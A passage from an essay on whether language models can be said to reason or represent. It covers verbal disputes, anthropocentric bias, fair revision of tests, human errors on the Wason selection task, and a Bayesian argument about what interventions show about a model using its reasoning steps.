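The disagreement also seems to be partly verbal. Suppose experiments convinced both Kambhampati and Bubeck that the model had assembled its proof from retrieved pieces. Kambhampati would conclude that it hadn't reasoned. Bubeck might still call it reasoning, because he thinks it more productive to talk about what models can do than about how they do it. In that case, they would agree about what the model did and disagree only about what to call it.

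Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two new ones. For example, "reasoning₁" could mean solving hard new problems correctly, and "reasoning₂" solving them by applying general procedures step by step. Both sides can then agree that the model reasons₁ in mathematics and still disagree about whether it reasons₂. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, already avoids the word "reasoning". He told Quanta Magazine that people want a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whatever they call it.

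People who argue about whether to use the word "reasoning" without a qualifier should know that they are arguing about how to use a word, but the argument is still worth having. Chalmers points out that it can matter a great deal whether a community counts some act as "torture", even when everyone agrees about what happened. "Reasoning" suggests that people can rely on the steps as well as the answer, which is partly why Lawrence and Maasch ask researchers and marketing staff not to use it for systems that fall short of their standard.

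### Two charges of bad faith

Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner note that, almost four centuries later, language models appear to challenge this claim. Yet many people who accept that models can hold a conversation deny that this is a sign of thought. Enthusiasts complain of an "AI effect", in which an ability stops counting as intelligence as soon as a machine has it.

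In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make the more precise complaint that researchers often hold models to human standards without justifying those standards. They describe two ways researchers do this.

A model may fail a test for some reason other than lacking the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and the models often did better by this second measure. Answering questions *about* grammar is an extra skill, which a model might lack even if it follows the grammar correctly.

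Another mistake is to assume that a system whose method is unlike ours can't have a real ability. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition which no person uses. They think it can add, because its method works for any numbers. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If a definition rules out computers because of what they are made of, no experiment could show that a computer meets it.

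*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". Critics respond by alleging the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a machine too readily.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled themselves about what their programs did by giving parts of them names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called "wishful mnemonics". According to Quanta Magazine, he advised a researcher to rename the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. This is much like Chalmers's method, applied to a computer program.

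Kambhampati makes a similar charge today. He describes people who credit models with abilities "because eventually that might become true anyway", and calls this investment rather than science.

People can use a word loosely without meaning to mislead. Millière and Buckner, citing Shevlin and Halina (2019), note that researchers in different disciplines use rich psychological terms differently. An engineer who calls every activation a "representation" may be following the custom of the field. The mistake is to show that a model has representations in this weak sense and then draw a conclusion that requires the strong sense.

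People trust a model's written steps because someone has called them reasoning. The word "horsepower", to which the Quanta Magazine article compares "reasoning", has no similar effect. We can talk about a car's horsepower without believing that there are horses in the engine or treating the car like a horse.

Both charges are about motives, which are hard to establish. Even a true charge wouldn't show that a definition is bad, since someone who adopts a definition just to win an argument may still have found an important difference.

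### When it is fair to change a test

In the 1990s, according to Quanta Magazine, it was hard to imagine how brute-force search could beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Suppose someone had said that only a thinking machine could do it. When a computer won by searching enormous numbers of positions, they could fairly say that chess had been a poor proxy for thinking. They had been wrong about what it takes to win at chess, but they hadn't necessarily changed what they meant by "thinking".

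Lawrence and Maasch quote François Chollet (2019), who thinks this has happened across the whole field. In his view, researchers rewarded performance on particular tasks without setting conditions on how systems achieved it, so they got systems that do the tasks well but mostly lack the kind of intelligence the field set out to build.

Defenders of models revise tests too. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that models did at least as well as the average person. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting along the shuffled alphabet, which models do badly without other software.

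That reply came after the bad result, but it could still be right. We can test it by helping the models to count and seeing whether they still fail. An excuse we can test like this is much better than one that would fit any result.

Someone who honestly stops counting chess as a sign of thought in machines also has to reconsider what it shows about people. They might still say that it is a good sign in people, because no person can search through as many positions as a chess program does. But they need some such reason to keep the test for people after dropping it for machines.

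### Five tests for a restriction

These cases suggest five tests of whether a restriction on a word like "reasoning" is principled:

1. There is a reason for it that doesn't depend on the system under discussion.
2. Its supporters apply it to people and animals in the same way.
3. Some possible evidence would show that a system meets it.
4. Knowing whether a system meets it helps us predict something.
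5. Its supporters didn't adopt it only because a system had met their previous standard.

None of these is decisive. Philosophers have written so much about reasoning that a critic looking for an independent reason can nearly always borrow a respectable definition that gives the answer they want. A restriction also doesn't have to be old to be good. Block published his lookup machine in 1981, so he can't have invented it to exclude today's chatbots, but the argument would be just as good if he had published it this year.

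Holding people and language models to the same standard may require testing them differently. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

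The demand for possible evidence would also exclude some good definitions. A flawless copy of a banknote is still a forgery, because whether a note is genuine depends on who printed it. Similarly, if "representation" is restricted to states with a history of selection, no test of a model's present abilities could show that it has the right history. This restriction is legitimate as long as its supporters admit that it concerns where a state came from and not what the model can do.

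A principled restriction on what counts as reasoning must rest on a difference that predicts something people want to know when they ask whether a system reasons, such as whether it will cope with a new problem. Predicting something else isn't enough, because almost any difference predicts something. For example, knowing that a system has neurons helps us predict how alcohol will affect it, but that isn't why we care whether it reasons.

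The timing of a change in standards can mislead us in both directions. A late change is suspicious but may be justified, because people often discover that a test was a poor proxy only when something unexpected passes it. And a critic who sets an impossible standard at the start never needs to change it. The best protection is the rule Lawrence and Maasch recommend to researchers, "Define, then measure". Both sides can say before an experiment which results would change their minds.

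### Would people pass?

The abstract form of the Wason selection task shows why it matters to apply a restriction to people too. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people correctly choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. The more realistic form of the task is about underage drinkers.

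Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite a study in which mathematics students and professional mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right. They also cite an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. For example, people often accept this one:

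*All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.*

The argument is invalid, because the people who write essays might not include any students. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", far fewer people accept it, although the logic is the same.

Lampinen and colleagues gave three kinds of new problems to people and to five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. In the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six.

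| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparisons, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." | High accuracy, with no significant effect of content | The same |
| Judging whether an argument is valid | More accurate when logic and belief agreed | The same for all five (p ≤ 0.01) |
| Choosing cards | No better than guessing overall, but better with realistic rules | Generally more accurate than people; significantly better with realistic rules in three of the five (p < 0.03) |

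Even the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on the card problem, beat guessing only when the rule was realistic.

These models are old, and the results don't show how models from late 2026 would perform. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found content effects in models across a wider range of logical rules, but adds that their causes remain poorly understood. The models' age doesn't affect the point about definitions, though. If being swayed by content disqualified a system from reasoning, it would disqualify most people. Lampinen and colleagues observe that critics who cite such errors assume that real reasoning handles symbols without regard to their meaning.

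The comparison removes an argument against the claim that models reason, but it doesn't support that claim. Models may have picked up these mistakes by imitating human text, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. Human and model mistakes also differ in detail. In the card task, people tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less often, but they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

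Someone with a strict definition could accept all this and say, without contradiction, that most people weren't reasoning when they chose D and 3. But it would be inconsistent to excuse people's errors as lapses while treating the same errors in models as proof that models can't reason, unless some further difference justifies it. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a version of this mistake that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", in which researchers judge machines against an exaggerated view of human competence.

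### The tests applied

The following table gives rough verdicts on five restrictions that critics have placed on "reasoning", "representation" or "world model".

| Restriction | Independent reason | Equal treatment | Possible evidence | Useful prediction | Not a late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition | Yes | Only if it also excludes unconscious inference | Unclear | Little so far | Yes |
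| Exact application of a specified rule | Yes | Not if it excuses people's slips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It only predicts tokens" | No | No | None | No | Yes, but only because nothing could meet it |
| Offline use | Yes | Only if it also excludes simple animal reactions | Yes, once "absent" is defined | Yes | Yes |
| Global coherence | Yes | Only if it tolerates some errors | Yes | Yes | It depends on what critics ask for next |

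Philosophers proposed the Taking Condition to account for inference in people, so its motive is independent of language models. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists find it over-intellectualised, because it excludes reasoning that may occur unconsciously or in animals. A defender who accepts those exclusions applies the condition consistently, but it is inconsistent to use it against a chatbot and then say that a dog worked out where its ball had gone.

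The condition is weakest on evidence, because its defenders need to say what would show that a system takes its premises to support its conclusion. One possible sign is that the system gives up the conclusion when it learns that the premises don't support it, while still accepting the premises. We can test models for this if defenders accept it as evidence. Defenders who wouldn't accept any result from a machine as evidence are no longer making a claim about what models can do.

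**Exact rule application** has a good motive, because people need to be able to trust systems used in medicine or policing. Lawrence and Maasch had language models in mind when they proposed it, but they don't try to settle whether current models reason, so they can't have designed it to exclude those models. They avoid the question of equal treatment by making no claims about natural intelligence. But they also want to measure progress towards "human-level reasoning", which is hard to do without asking how people would score, and people don't always apply rules exactly, as the mathematicians who chose the wrong cards show.

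It would be odd to call those mathematicians incapable of reasoning, but we can still reasonably want machines to be more reliable than they were. We expect a calculator to make fewer mistakes than an accountant. That is a reason to set a stricter standard for trusting machines, but the standard doesn't have to be a definition of reasoning.

The claim that a model "only predicts tokens" fails almost every test. It rests on the redescription fallacy. The same argument would show that people only ever reproduce, because natural selection favoured reproduction. No experiment could count against the claim either, since a model that applied modus ponens perfectly would still produce tokens.

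People who say this may have a better claim in mind, and we can find it by asking what they mean "only" to exclude. If they mean that a model relies on memorised phrases, evidence could prove them wrong, as it would for the small network that learned to follow chains of assignments.

**Offline use** is a principled requirement for a world model used in planning, because a system that can simulate the results of its actions should cope better when its goal changes. The requirement comes from research on planning and wasn't invented to exclude language models. But it is much less convincing as a requirement for *every* representation, and anyone who applies it that way to models should also deny that a toad's response to a fly involves a representation.

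Global coherence is the most principled restriction of these, because one version of Othello-GPT met it and the other failed. The standard must allow some errors, or few people would meet it.

Critics might object that the network that passed relies on many local rules, and require one compact algorithm instead. That may be reasonable, but it is a new requirement. A critic who switches to it after the network has passed should say what a network with one algorithm could do that this one can't.

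Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, asks the same question about extra conditions on world models in general: what do we gain from the "extra baggage"? His own definition is fairly relaxed, and would count a suitable database as a world model. But he requires a world model to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, so that a water clock doesn't count as understanding time. He admits there is no principled cut-off. The condition would apparently exclude Othello-GPT, which represents only a board. So even someone who is generous to language models needs some restriction, and it can exclude a system that others treat as the standard example.

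### Can a critic have it both ways?

A critic might claim that models don't use much of the reasoning they write, because altering many of the steps hardly changes the answer. The same critic might deny that a model must be using an internal state just because altering that state changes the answer. The critic can hold both positions without a double standard if having an effect is necessary for use but not sufficient, since a lack of effect would then rule out use, while an effect would leave the question open.

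The critic is entitled to say that an effect doesn't *prove* use, but not that it is no evidence at all. Let U be the claim that a model uses a state, and E the finding that altering the state changes the output. Then

P(U) = P(U | E) × P(E) + P(U | not E) × P(not E)

The probability that the model uses the representation, as judged before the experiment, is therefore a weighted average of the probabilities after the two possible results. If finding no effect would lower that probability, finding an effect must raise it.

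Suppose we start with a 50% probability that a model uses a given state, and that an edit changes the output for 90% of the states the model uses and 40% of those it doesn't. The probability then falls to about 14% if the edit has no effect and rises to about 69% if it has one.

The two results can differ in strength even more than this. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that the model uses a state, that altering a used state would always change the output, and that altering an unused one would change it 85% of the time. Finding no effect would then rule out use, while finding an effect would raise the probability of use only to 54%. This critic can consistently treat the absence of an effect as decisive and its presence as very weak evidence.

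But this assumes that use always shows up as an effect, and it may not. Another part of the network may compensate for an edit, and a written step may matter only through later steps. Anyone who explains a missing effect inside a network this way, whether enthusiast or critic, has to allow the same explanation for written steps.

Critics have one good reason to ask for more evidence about internal states than about written steps, which is that an activation has no public meaning. If a model writes that the ball is under cup 3, we know from ordinary English what the sentence means and what would make it false. Millière and Buckner say that without a theory of what an internal state is supposed to be about, we can't tell a representation from a mere causal mediator. But a critic who says that a model doesn't use the *meaning* of its written steps also has to test for meaning, not just for whether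 the steps have an effect.
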